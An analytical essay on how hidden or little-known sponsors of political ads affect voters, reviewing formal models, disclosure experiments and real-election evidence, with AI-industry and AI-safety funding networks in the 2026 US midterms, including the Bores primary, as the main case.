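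When an ad's sponsor is hidden, voters can't judge the sponsor itself, only the kind of group that runs such ads. If they think most of those groups have interests opposed to their own, they should ignore the message, so an honest group that hides its sponsorship loses its audience too.

A listener who doubts a speaker's motives can still believe the claim if somebody may check it, if lying carries a penalty, or if speaking takes enough money or effort to show that the speaker cares. Campaign finance law could provide the checks and penalties, though less so while the FEC lacks the members to enforce it. Lupia recommended making it easier to "follow the money."

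In the model, an untrustworthy speaker always wants the opposite of what the listener wants. Real life is less harsh in this respect, because a company's interests sometimes match the public's.

### What a donor gains by hiding

Candidates can hide what they will do once elected, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with ballot measures. *Dark Money and Voter Learning* (Schnakenberg, Schumock and Turner, 2023) models an election with this problem. Its main players are voters and a donor with extreme views. The donor has private information about the candidate's quality and true beliefs. Voters lack this information, but they can learn about the candidate's quality from ads, which may come from the donor or a neutral source.

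When voters know who paid for an ad, it raises their opinion of the candidate's quality but also makes them wonder why this donor chose this candidate. An extreme donor gains most by electing somebody who agrees with them, so the payment is evidence that the candidate is extreme. Suppose an investor who wants almost no AI rules pays for an ad about a candidate's record of repairing roads. Even if the ad is accurate, a voter who wants some AI rules could conclude that the candidate is competent but on the investor's side.

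Some voters may react badly simply because they dislike this sort of money, whoever gives it. Research by the political scientist Michelangelo Landgrave found that Republicans and independents share Democrats' concerns about corporate donations, according to CU Boulder's *Voters’ dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines* (2025).

When the donor is hidden, voters still learn about the roads but not about the investor. However, voters in the model know that donors can hide, so they can no longer take any ad at face value, including the neutral ones.

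In an invented example, half of all competent candidates share the investor's views. The investor pays for ads for 90 percent of those who do and 30 percent of those who don't, so when an ad carries the investor's name, the chance that the candidate shares those views rises from 50 to 75 percent. A civic group advertises for 60 percent of competent candidates whatever they believe, so its ads leave the chance at 50 percent. If voters can't tell the two sponsors apart and both are equally common, every ad puts the chance at about 63 percent. The investor's candidates benefit because voters suspect them less, while the civic group's candidates come under suspicion because of the investor's ads.

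Schnakenberg and colleagues conclude that this general scepticism can also hurt donors, because it makes their own ads less persuasive. A donor could therefore be better off if nobody could hide, but still choose to hide while others can, since one donor's disclosure would do little to restore voters' confidence in everyone else's ads.

The result depends on the donor's views being far from the voters', so it gives a donor with popular views no reason to hide. In Prat's older model, from *Campaign Advertising and Voter Welfare*, an interest group's money is good news about a candidate, because the group has inside information and contributes only when that information is favourable. But in return for the money, the candidate moves towards the policy the group wants. Whether a donor's name helps or hurts a candidate thus depends on what voters think the donor was paying for.

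### What politicians learn from open and secret money

Politicians watch campaign money too, and can learn about policy from it. Schnakenberg and Turner (2023), in *Dark Money and Politician Learning*, start from a case where donors must disclose everything. A donor who knows that a policy works well may then spend against their own electoral interests as a costly signal that it does. Suppose a company says that one federal AI standard would benefit everyone, and a moderate legislator doubts it. If the company openly spends money to elect that legislator over an opponent who would do whatever the company asked, the legislator has some reason to think the company believes its claim.

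Dark money makes public spending a less reliable signal. The company could back the moderate in public and secretly pay for ads for the opponent, offsetting the electoral effect of its public support. Legislators know this, so they give public support less weight. A donor with good information then has to spend more in public to be believed, which Schnakenberg and Turner describe as a rise in the electoral price of influencing policy. They expect that allowing dark money will tend to increase visible spending on moderate candidates and reduce it on extreme ones. A change in disclosure rules could therefore change the FEC totals even if donors' goals stayed the same.

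In 2026, both main AI funding networks gave openly to candidates of both parties, which could be a sign that they sincerely believe in their policies. But both networks also include nonprofits that need not name their donors, so a legislator can't rule out that a public supporter also worked against them in private. There is no evidence that any of these donors did so, though in the model the possibility is enough to make open giving a weaker sign of sincerity.

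### A worked illustration

In another invented example, a state puts an AI measure on the ballot, and a voter with no other information thinks it is as likely to be good as bad. An AI company praises such measures 90 percent of the time whether they are good or bad, because its support depends on its own costs. A parents' group praises 80 percent of good measures and 20 percent of bad ones. The voter hears an ad praising the measure.

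A voter can estimate the chance that a praised measure is good by imagining 100 good measures and 100 bad ones and counting how many of each would get praise. The chance is the number of praised good measures divided by the total number praised.

| Who the voter thinks is speaking | Good measures praised | Bad measures praised | Chance that the measure is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, by name | 90 | 90 | 50% |
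| The parents' group, by name | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Hidden, equally likely to be either | 85 | 55 | 61% |
| Hidden, with 80% of such groups being company fronts | 88 | 76 | 54% |

Voters learn nothing from praise they know comes from the company, because the company would have given it anyway. Hiding the sponsor makes that praise more credible. If half of such groups are fronts, the company gains 11 points of credibility per ad and the parents' group loses 19. The company praises more measures, so across all ads its gains exactly equal the parents' group's losses. Secrecy here moves credibility from the parents' group, which earned it, to the company, which didn't, without adding any overall.

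As fronts become more common, a company gains less credibility by using one. When 80 percent of groups are fronts, the company gains only 4 points, and the parents' group loses 26. Each company still does better by hiding than by giving its name, so none has a reason to stop.

Whether hiding the sponsor hurts voters depends on how confident they need to be to vote yes. If a voter who needs to be at least 60 percent confident knew the sponsor, they would vote yes on measures the parents' group praised and no on those the company praised. If they are 61 percent confident without knowing the sponsor, they vote yes in both cases and approve bad measures the company praised. If they are only 54 percent confident, they vote no in both cases and reject good measures the parents' group praised. A voter who needs only 50 percent confidence loses nothing on average, because knowing that the company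 was the sponsor would have left them guessing anyway.

The "company" could be any sponsor whose praise doesn't depend on whether the measure is good, such as a philanthropist who would support every restriction on AI or a firm that would oppose every one. The "parents' group" could be a trade association, if it had a record of opposing bad measures that would have benefited its members.

The last two rows also apply to groups that disclose their funding. A parents' group can list all its donors on its website, but a voter who never visits the site sees only a pleasant name at the end of an ad, and knows that companies use pleasant names too. The group therefore loses credibility because other groups hide their donors.

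### Why don't honest groups simply reveal themselves?

In the illustration, a hidden parents' group could raise the voter's belief from 61 to 80 percent by proving who it is. The voter would then know that any group still hiding was a company, so hiding would no longer help it. With many kinds of sponsor, the same thing would happen in stages. The most credible would come forward first, which would make those still hidden look worse on average. The next most credible would then want to come forward too, until only the least credible remained hidden. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked in politics, disclosure laws would hardly be necessary.

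Some groups disclose their donors, at least in part. Public First Action, for example, has named Anthropic but not its other donors. Partial disclosure is a problem for the theory because it leaves voters guessing about the remaining donors.

Disclosure has drawbacks, most obviously that donors may leave. Opponents of disclosure laws, such as the Cato Institute, point to retribution against people whose gifts became public. But if voters reasoned as they do in the illustration, these losses would have to be very large to explain why honest groups hide their sponsors. A parents' group that discloses its sponsor raises each listener's belief by 30 points, while one that hides its sponsor raises it by 11. The group would therefore persuade more in total by disclosing, even if losing donors shrank its audience by 60 percent.

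Disclosure also helps voters only if they believe it, and a sponsor's identity can be hard to prove. A company can claim to be a parents' group, and a real parents' group may be able to show only that its money came from another nonprofit.

Studies suggest that companies respond to these costs much as the theory implies. UT Austin's *Study shines light on why companies use a variety of dark money* (2023) describes a mathematical model that predicts companies will hide more when hiding costs them less, when a lawmaker is hard to win over, and when the company itself would get most of the benefit or bear most of the cost. Denes and Scanlon (2025), in *Shining a Light on Firms' Political Connections*, found that companies do disclose their dark money contributions when staying silent becomes more costly. If so, companies with a lot at stake are overrepresented among hidden sponsors, and a careful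 voter should assume more fronts than the 50 percent in the third row.

### Do voters notice that a name is missing?

This assumes that voters notice they don't know who paid and know that front groups exist. Many voters probably do neither. A voter who thinks "Parents for Safe AI" is a group of parents will be 80 percent confident in the measure, whoever is behind the name. The honest group then loses nothing, and the company gains 30 points instead of 11.

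This also removes most of the reason to disclose. Suppose a quarter of voters are suspicious, as in the third row of the table, and the rest believe the name. A parents' group that stayed hidden would leave the average voter at about 75 percent, against 80 percent if it proved who it was. It would then do better to stay hidden if disclosure lost it more than about 16 percent of its audience. Unravelling stops when few voters draw conclusions from silence, which probably explains how much money stays hidden better than fear of retribution does.

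The pattern of dark money spending fits this explanation. Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022) found in *Disclosure in Democracy* that dark money more often supports candidates in competitive races and in places with less education and poorer sources of information, and that groups spend it just before an election. Fewer voters in such places are likely to ask who paid, and late spending gives journalists little time to tell them. But competitive races attract every kind of money, so that part of the pattern is weak evidence about the role of secrecy.

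A sponsor's name can also mislead voters. Sheppard (2026), in *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC*, describes groups that borrow the other side's slogans, and an experiment in which misleading sponsor names changed people's opinions of proposed laws. Strong partisans' opinions changed the most. The formal models leave this out, because their voters may be uncertain about a sponsor but are never systematically wrong.

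News stories about front groups would make voters more suspicious, which would take away most of what companies gain from trusting voters. The suspicious voters' confidence in the honest parents' group would also fall, from 80 percent to 61 percent or less.

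## Do people judge a message or a candidate differently once they know who paid?

Formal models of voting assume that people change their minds about a message when they learn who is behind it. Political scientists have tested this by showing people the same ad with different sponsors, or the same candidate with different funding, and comparing their reactions. The sponsor or funding does affect people's reactions, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and most of the evidence comes from fictional elections.

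### Attack ads from unknown groups

An ad attacking a candidate works better when an unfamiliar group runs it than when the opposing candidate does. Brooks and Murov found this in an experiment on a large, geographically representative sample of US adults, according to Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012). Dowling and Wichowsky ran three more experiments for *Attacks without consequence* (2015), varying only the sponsor of a negative ad. Candidates benefited when a party attacked their opponent for them, and benefited more when a group did. One likely reason is that voters who dislike an attack blame the candidate who made it, so a candidate who leaves the attack to a group avoids most of the blame.

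*Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024) describes an experiment in which an invented group, Citizens for a Safer America, was as persuasive as the National Rifle Association (NRA), even among people who liked the NRA.

These effects can occur even when donors are public, as long as viewers don't recognise the group's name. Think Big, which names its donors, should therefore benefit as much as Jobs and Democracy PAC, most of whose money comes from undisclosed donors.

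Telling viewers who a group's donors are reduces the advantage its ad has over a candidate's. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky varied how much people learned about the donors behind an unknown group's attack ad. Those who learned about the donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler compared a group's ad with a candidate's and told some viewers about the group's donors, either in a news report or in the ad itself. The group's ad was more effective than the candidate's when viewers knew nothing about the donors, and equally effective when they did.

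Ridout and colleagues also found that groups funded by small donors did no better after disclosure than groups funded by large ones. This is odd if viewers were judging the donors, since small donors are usually more popular. Perhaps any list of donors makes viewers see a group they had thought neutral as a participant in the campaign. If so, a safety-side group with many small donors would gain less from disclosing them than it might hope.

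### What should the end of an ad tell people?

Disclosure laws mostly work through the few seconds at the end of an ad, so the wording there matters. For *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (2016), Dowling, Fowler and colleagues paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about an invented state senate race, rated both candidates, watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and rated the candidates again.

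The ad had several endings. One had no disclaimer, and another had the standard one, which said that a group called USA Forward had paid for the ad. A third added that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors", a warning to viewers that the law professor Heather Gerken had proposed. Another listed the group's four top donors, with gifts of $1.1 million to $3 million. The last named Erickson's opponent as the sponsor.

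Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whichever ending the ad had, and only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him. That share was highest when the ad came from his opponent or listed the top donors. But the donor list made a statistically significant difference only when compared with the ending that mentioned secret donors. The difference between listing donors and using the standard disclaimer, or none, could have been due to chance.

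Dowling and colleagues concluded that a top-donor list seems to be a viable reform. I would put less weight on the result, since there were seven versions of the ad (they reported five), with about 290 viewers each. With so few viewers, only a difference in votes of around six percentage points or more would be statistically significant. The list may therefore have reduced the ad's effect on votes by several points or not at all. The script also complained about Erickson's "special interests", which might have made all the viewers think about money before the disclaimer appeared.

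Gerken's proposal fared worse, since disclosing that the ad had secret donors didn't make it less effective. Dowling and colleagues suggest the wording was too subtle for most viewers to notice.

### Ballot measures

Ballot measures are the closest match to fights over AI rules. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) used six ads from real ballot campaigns and varied what the disclosure revealed. A "veiled" disclosure gave only the campaign's name, which can hide the main donor, while a fuller disclosure named the donor.

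In three of the six cases, support for the measure was the same whether the ad had a veiled disclosure or none. Naming a distrusted donor produced a backlash, and veiled disclosures seemed to make such donors' arguments more persuasive. Two of the cases may also have had ceiling effects, meaning the ad had already persuaded nearly everyone it could, so a disclosure could have little effect.

Lesenyie discusses one campaign that resembles the AI fights in that a company tried to limit what local governments could do. In 2010 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) gave $46.4 million of the $46.5 million behind California's Proposition 16. The measure would have required a two-thirds vote, instead of a simple majority, before a community could set up its own public electricity supplier. The company created and wholly funded the group Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote. Its opponents, who could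 afford only internet ads, named their campaign Stop the PG&E Powergrab, so voters could see who was on the other side. Proposition 16 lost by 53 to 47 percent.

Lesenyie's policy brief *Reading the Fine Print?* (2016) gave "Citizens for Safety" as an example of a name that can deceive voters. It claimed that the usual disclosure always let unknown groups persuade people as well as credible, well-known ones did, but the 2020 article reports deception only in some cases. The brief also found that people remembered the sponsor no better when the disclosure came in the first five seconds of an ad instead of the last five, so moving the disclosure probably won't help.

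In the 2024 paper, Lesenyie tested whether disclosure still matters when voters hear from both sides, as they usually do. The 327 participants, all students and most of them liberal, saw ads from three California campaigns. Some versions named a funder whom students in a separate survey had rated as credible. Some students also read a newspaper editorial arguing the opposite case before they saw the ad. The table shows the percentage who took the ad's side.

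| Measure, and the funder named | Ad alone, no funder | Ad alone, funder named | After the editorial, no funder | After the editorial, funder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote for public electricity (Sierra Club) | 76 | 75 | 49 | 67 |
| Two-thirds vote for new state fees (Nature Conservancy) | 75 | 73 | 61 | 60 |
| Labels on genetically modified food (Whole Foods) | 78 | 73 | 67 | 67 |

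Naming the funder helped in one of the six comparisons, by 18 points. Lesenyie thinks the electricity measure was different because it had no partisan associations, so people looked for any cue they could find. Reading the editorial lowered agreement with the undisclosed ad by 11 to 27 points. At most about 80 students saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a funder effect of a few points. Still, an argument from the other side clearly mattered more than a small-print funding disclosure. The experiment covered only credible funders, so it offers little evidence about hidden donors whom voters would dislike.

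### Does disclosure add anything to what voters already know?

Voters can often learn which interests support a measure from rallies, voter guides or opponents' ads. Primo argues in *Information at the Margin* (2013) that disclosure laws are useful only to the extent that they add to this information. In October 2010, Primo surveyed 1,066 registered voters in Florida about a hypothetical measure to end a tax break for businesses that knowingly employ unauthorised immigrants.

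Group A saw only the measure. Group B could also read ten newspaper articles, a voter guide and an ad from each side. Group C had all of that plus two articles about who had funded the campaigns. Everyone then tried to identify which side each of 13 interest groups was on.

Groups A and B got an average of 4.8 right and group C got 5.7. Few people in group C opened the articles about money, so Primo compared people by what they had read. Members of group C who read only the voter guide identified 2.58 more positions than group A, and those who also read an article about money identified 2.62 more. Primo concludes that the voter guide accounted for the improvement and disclosure added almost nothing.

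This conclusion rests on only about 17 members of group C who read the voter guide alone and about 25 who read it with an article about money. The standard errors Primo reports imply that the true difference could be as large as two and a half positions in either direction. Group C's better overall score isn't good evidence for disclosure either, because people in group C who read nothing scored about 0.9 positions better than people in group B who read nothing. That gap is as large as the one between the two whole groups, and the articles about money can't explain it.

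Primo's article discloses that the Institute for Justice, which brings lawsuits against disclosure laws, paid for the survey and that Primo presented the results as an expert witness in two states. Primo also acknowledges that the survey wasn't designed to test front groups, although the results were similar for groups whose names suggested a clear position. Voters could learn the position of Color of Justice or McDonald's in many ways, but they may have no other information by which to judge a front group.

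I find Primo's figures on reading more convincing than the comparison of scores. Nearly 40 percent of people who had the option to read something read nothing. In group C, about 7 percent opened one of the two articles about money and about 8 percent opened the other, fewer than opened any other item. So people can miss funding that is on the public record even when an article about it is one click away.

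### What a candidate's funding says about the candidate

Voters also use funding to judge candidates. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* (Dowling and Miller, 2017) reports two survey experiments that varied a hypothetical candidate's funding. People rated the candidate higher when most of the money came from individuals rather than interest groups. Self-funded candidates did better if they had made their money in business than if they had inherited it, but only among voters of their own party.

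Wood (2022), in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, tested secrecy more directly in two experiments about primaries for an open state senate seat. In 2015, 504 people in a national survey compared two invented candidates from the same party. They read that Julia Johnson's ideology matched their own and that Pearl Conley's was 20 points away on a 100-point scale. Some respondents also saw transparency grades from a group of nonpartisan advocates, which gave Johnson a C because groups with anonymous donors had supported her and Conley an A because she and the groups supporting her had disclosed more than the law required.

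Without the grades, people rated both candidates at 55.3. With them, Johnson fell to 45.9 and Conley rose to 59.9. The likelihood of voting for Johnson fell from 54.8 to 45.6, while the likelihood of voting for Conley rose by about four points. Johnson's ratings fell even though the support she received was legal and the groups, not Johnson, had chosen to keep their donors secret.

The grades probably exaggerate the effect, because a C next to an A shows people which candidate to prefer, unlike a line in a campaign filing. People also had little else to judge by, since they ignored the candidates' difference in ideology and liked both equally until they saw the grades.

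In Wood's 2019 experiment, 1,490 participants first stated their views on two policies. One or two weeks later, they chose one candidate from each of six pairs of primary candidates, who varied at random in policy, background, persuasiveness, fundraising and other traits. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each trait changes the chance that people pick a candidate, averaging over all the others.

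| What people read about the candidate | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors | Had such support | +6.2 points |
| Raised money for such a group before declaring | Had such support | +1 point, which could be chance |
| Published a map of donors online | Complied with disclosure rules | +2.6 points |
| Missed filing deadlines | Complied with disclosure rules | −12 points |
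| Left contributions out of reports | Complied with disclosure rules | −12 points |

Candidates who discouraged secret donors had an advantage of 4 to 7 points whether or not they agreed with the voter on policy, except in the rare cases where the two were at opposite extremes. The advantage was 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, and people at both ideological extremes also favored these candidates. Because people in the experiment read something about secret donors for every candidate, the 6.2-point advantage could be a reward for rejecting secret money, a punishment for having it, or both.

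### Why some effects are so much larger than others

The effect of disclosure depends largely on what else voters know. Wood cites earlier research which found that party influences voters more than disclosure does in a general election, so a Democrat who learns that a secretive group supports the Democratic candidate will usually vote for that candidate anyway. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so who funds them is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

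Ballot measures also lack party labels, so disclosure should matter there too, but the evidence is weaker than for primaries. Voters can read what a measure would do, and often an official guide with arguments from both sides. In Lesenyie's experiments, disclosure mattered a lot for some measures and not at all for others. I expect the largest effects on obscure, technical measures with few familiar supporters or opponents. Many AI rules fit that description, at least until a campaign makes them well known.

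Naming a credible funder usually changed nothing, while naming a distrusted one hurt the message. The average effect of disclosure therefore depends heavily on which donors the researchers chose to name.

Secrecy itself hurt Johnson but not USA Forward's ad. The two cases differ in that Wood's participants read an explicit judgement about secret donors, while the ad's viewers had to notice a clause in a disclaimer. Wood also asked about the candidate who benefited from the money, while the ad attacked somebody else. A viewer can distrust USA Forward and still believe that Erickson raised his own pay. A group that hides its donors therefore risks little by saying so at the end of an attack ad. The candidate it helps could lose more if an opponent makes the secrecy an issue, because voters would then judge the candidate for accepting the help.

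### What the experiments leave out

Erickson, an invented candidate, saw his rating fall by more than a fifth of the scale after a single ad because nobody had heard of him. A senator with a long record would lose far less, so learning who paid for the ad would undo less damage. Invented candidates are more realistic in a primary for an open state seat, where many voters don't recognise the names.

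Most of the experiments also showed people one message, once, and asked for their opinion within minutes. In a real campaign, people may see dozens of ads over several months. Repetition might strengthen the effect of a sponsor's name or make people stop noticing it, and people might forget what they learned about donors sooner than they forget the attack. Experiments show the donors' names together with the ad, but in real campaigns the names often appear weeks later in a filing, if at all. The estimates for ads are therefore close to the best case for disclosure.

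Another problem is that people who join online survey panels tend to be more interested in politics than the average American. Wood acknowledges this and thinks it makes the effects look smaller than they are. It could also make them look larger, since people who follow politics are more likely to know why anonymous donors might matter. Mechanical Turk workers also watch the whole ad because they are paid to, whereas Primo's participants could skip the material, and many did.

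### A lottery for auditors

Evidence from real elections avoids these problems, but researchers can rarely control who learns what. One exception came in the late 1970s, when the newly created FEC audited the 1976 campaign finances of a random subset of House members running for re-election and announced the results before the 1978 election. About half of the audited members had major violations, such as excessive contributions or illegal spending.

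Grose and Wood (2021), in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators' Election Outcomes and Behavior*, used the FEC's audit lottery to estimate how exposed violations affected election results. According to their summary on Good Authority, a political science website, members of Congress with exposed violations did about five percentage points worse in the general election than members the FEC hadn't audited.

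Only the audits were random, so simply comparing violators with everyone else could mislead. Grose and Wood used two-stage least squares, which in effect attributes the entire average difference between audited and unaudited members to those with violations. If half of the audited members had violations, an average loss of about 2.5 points among all audited members would become an estimated loss of 5 points among violators.

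This works only if a clean audit doesn't lose a member votes, and members may not have believed that. On average, audited members made one more trip home to their districts than the others. Grose and Wood suspect that members with clean audits also feared that voters wouldn't understand the random selection. If some voters did punish members merely for being audited, a violation itself lost a member less than five points.

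The 1978 election also came soon after Watergate, a scandal that involved illegal campaign money, so voters were probably unusually sensitive to the subject. Partisan loyalty has since become much stronger. Scott Basinger's research on the following four decades found no link between campaign finance scandals and votes, but it had no lottery, so the members with scandals may have differed from others in many ways. Grose and Wood concede that the effect could be smaller today.

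The audits exposed lawbreaking, but most dark money is legal. In Wood's conjoint experiment, breaking the disclosure rules affected people's choices about twice as much as having secret support rather than discouraging it. If that ratio holds in real elections, a House member whose legal secret money was exposed would have lost perhaps two or three points in 1978, and would probably lose less now.

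### What dark money buys in real elections

Denes and colleagues tracked $2.1 billion in federal election spending linked to 118 dark money groups between 2008 and 2018. Spending on congressional races rose from $23 million in 2008 to $329 million in 2018. The groups spent about two-thirds of their money opposing candidates, while companies, unions and trade associations mostly spent theirs supporting candidates. Dark money therefore goes mainly to attacks, where experiments find an unknown sponsor most useful.

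Denes and colleagues estimated the effect of the ads by comparing precincts on either side of television market borders, which can be only a few miles apart but see different ads. In the 2016 and 2018 House elections, 10 percent more dark money advertising was associated with 1.8 percent more votes for the candidate it favoured, for example 509 votes in a precinct instead of 500. Turnout rose by only 0.4 percent, so much of the gain probably came from people who would otherwise have voted for someone else. The estimate barely changed when they used a 5-mile or 25-mile band around the border instead of a 10-mile one. This is decent evidence that the ads work, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from secrecy.

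Their evidence on winning is weaker. In *Discussion of Disclosure in Democracy* (2021), slides on an earlier draft, the economist Luigi Zingales asked whether the groups were "betting on winners". The draft found that 25 percent more dark money against a candidate was associated with a three-point lower chance of winning, which would also happen if groups preferred to attack candidates who were already losing. The later version looks at ads across whole districts, where the border comparison doesn't help, and the link with winning shrinks after accounting for other political ads, party and incumbency. The same objection applies to a figure Dowling and colleagues quote from the 2014 state elections. Nonprofits that hid their donors got the result they wanted in 63 percent of the races they spent on, compared with just under half for all independent groups.

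Politicians with dark money support also backed a larger share of business-friendly bills than other members did, by 5.6 percentage points, and were more likely to get seats on budget and finance committees. Donors may be influencing these politicians, or they may only be choosing candidates who already agree with them. Denes and colleagues also report that 10 percent more dark money went with a rise of 7 to 8 points in support for such bills. That figure is hard to believe because it would make a small increase matter more than having any dark money at all.

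Spending records could also miss part of the influence. Zingales suggested that a group with a lot of secret money can affect legislators without spending any of it, because legislators avoid positions that might provoke the group. Comparing politicians who received support with those who didn't can't detect this, since both groups may be equally afraid.

Dark money was associated with a lower chance of re-election. Among politicians who ran again, those with 10 percent more dark money support in the previous election were about 1.1 points less likely to win. Denes and colleagues suggest that voters remove politicians who serve their donors instead of their constituents. A simpler explanation is that dark money tends to go to close races, and narrow winners are more likely to lose next time, whoever paid for the ads. Because the donors' names were secret, voters could at most have been reacting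 to how the politician had voted, or to news that a secretive group had helped.

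## What did the 2026 US elections show about voters and AI money?

Publicly named donors gave roughly 60 percent of the $62.8 million that the two main AI networks spent on candidates in the 2026 midterms. Voters could have looked up who paid for most of the ads, so these elections are mostly a test of unnoticed funding, where the donor's name is public but few people know it.

### How many people had heard of the groups?

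In May 2026, Politico published a poll of 2,035 American adults, conducted between April 11 and 14 with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms*. Only 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future, and 3 percent had heard of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, according to Politico's article as reposted in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). By comparison, 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association and 36 percent of Planned Parenthood Action Fund. Asked who was spending the most on the midterms, 29 percent wrongly named the oil and gas industry, the most common answer.

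Even 9 percent probably overstates how many people knew about the funding. Some people tell pollsters they have heard of a group because its name sounds familiar, and even those who do know the name may not know who the donors are. The ads carried the names of affiliates such as Think Big and American Mission, so viewers also had to know that these belonged to Leading the Future. But the poll was national and came before the most expensive primary, and recognition was probably higher where the ads ran.

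The pollster, Public First, has the same name as the safety side's network, but the two appear to be otherwise unrelated. Public First's *How We Help Clients* describes a consultancy with headquarters in London and an office in Washington, while Public First Action is a nonprofit founded by two former US congressmen. According to the consultancy, its clients include Google and Meta, and Google commissioned it to study AI's opportunities in Asia and the Pacific. Any bias from these business ties would favour the industry side, but the results went the other way.

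The poll also presented hypothetical contests between candidates with different backers. People were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies. This is weaker evidence about money than it looks, because a candidate whose backers want looser rules probably wants them too. People who prefer strict rules therefore had a good reason to reject that candidate even if they didn't care about the funding. Two-thirds of those polled wanted lawmakers either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for it. To isolate the effect of the money, the pollster would have had to hold the candidates' positions fixed and vary only the backers, as Wood did with secret donors.

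In October, voters in key states rated AI campaign money as more politically toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Both polls drew respondents' attention to the money, which the ads rarely did.

### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai, writing for the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates. Both networks ran ads that praised President Trump to Republican audiences and attacked him to Democratic ones, and the ads often didn't mention AI at all. None of these four did:

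| Network | Super PAC | Candidate | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | "MAGA warrior" |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Critical of Trump |
| Public First | Defending Our Values PAC | Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Supportive of Trump |

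Other ads covered the usual campaign issues. One praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic representative from Oregon, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs, according to News Times (2026).

An ad like this makes the donor's name almost useless as a cue. In California in 1988, voters could see from the ballot that the issue was car insurance, so they only had to learn which side the insurers were on. A Texan who saw the Gober ad would have had to learn that American Mission belongs to Leading the Future, that Leading the Future's money comes mainly from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, that these donors want lighter AI rules, and that Gober might vote for such rules. A complete list of donors at the end of the ad would have supplied only the donors' names. Those names might not even have suggested AI, since Andreessen Horowitz is also one of the main funders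 of the crypto super PAC Fairshake.

Viewers can't identify the sponsor from the message either, although they might be able to if the ad were about AI policy. If both networks are equally likely to run pro-Trump ads for Republicans, such an ad doesn't help a viewer tell which network ran it.

The industry side had an obvious motive for leaving AI out of its ads, since its position polls badly, but the safety side left it out too, although its position is popular. Campaign strategists on both sides most likely thought Trump would move more votes than AI would. Campaigning this way is common and legal, but it means a voter can help elect a candidate for opposing Trump without learning that the ad's sponsor cared about AI instead.

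Some ads did discuss AI. An early one against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, said that laws like the one he had sponsored would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

### The Bores race

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers the middle of Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the primary winner was almost certain to take his seat in November. Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for Palantir, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future made Bores its main target.

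By March, the network had spent $1.95 million on ads attacking Bores, and the safety side had spent about $600,000 supporting him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A poll from Public First Action, which supported Bores, gave him 20 percent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg. By the eve of the June 23 vote, the two networks had spent more than $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their final total at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their spending on all primaries. A super PAC launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million more in support of Bores.

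Lasher won, but the safety side's supporters still described the race as a failure for Leading the Future. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. NPR also thought the ads had mostly raised Bores's profile. Bores thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises a report by The Intercept.

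The attacks may have helped Bores, but the evidence is weak. Most little-known candidates start in single digits and rise as they campaign. The 20 percent figure came from a group on his side, and the safety side spent millions on ads for him after that poll. The attacks might have gained him votes through publicity and lost him more through their content. Nobody can separate these effects using the final vote count.

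The result doesn't show what voters think of AI rules either. Leading the Future's main target lost, but the winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The group didn't celebrate in public, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible for the result. It may also have stayed quiet to avoid drawing attention to money that many voters dislike.

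Bores's race also doesn't show how voters treat a candidate backed by AI money, because both sides had it. A voter who objected to all AI money could have counted it against Bores as well as against the groups attacking him. Voters who followed the story may have been wrong about who paid for the ads supporting him. NPR described Anthropic as backing the super PACs that supported Bores, but Anthropic said nobody could use its donation for that. If so, the coverage named a familiar company in place of an unknown donor.

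### Making the money an issue

Other candidates and activists tried to use AI money as an argument against the people it helped. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won a race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost. Another Utah Republican, Karianne Lisonbee, tried to make Representative Blake Moore's position on a large data centre project the main issue in their primary, but lost. Axios concluded from that day's results that challenging the industry wasn't proving politically toxic. The results support that conclusion better than they support the idea that challenging the industry wins votes.

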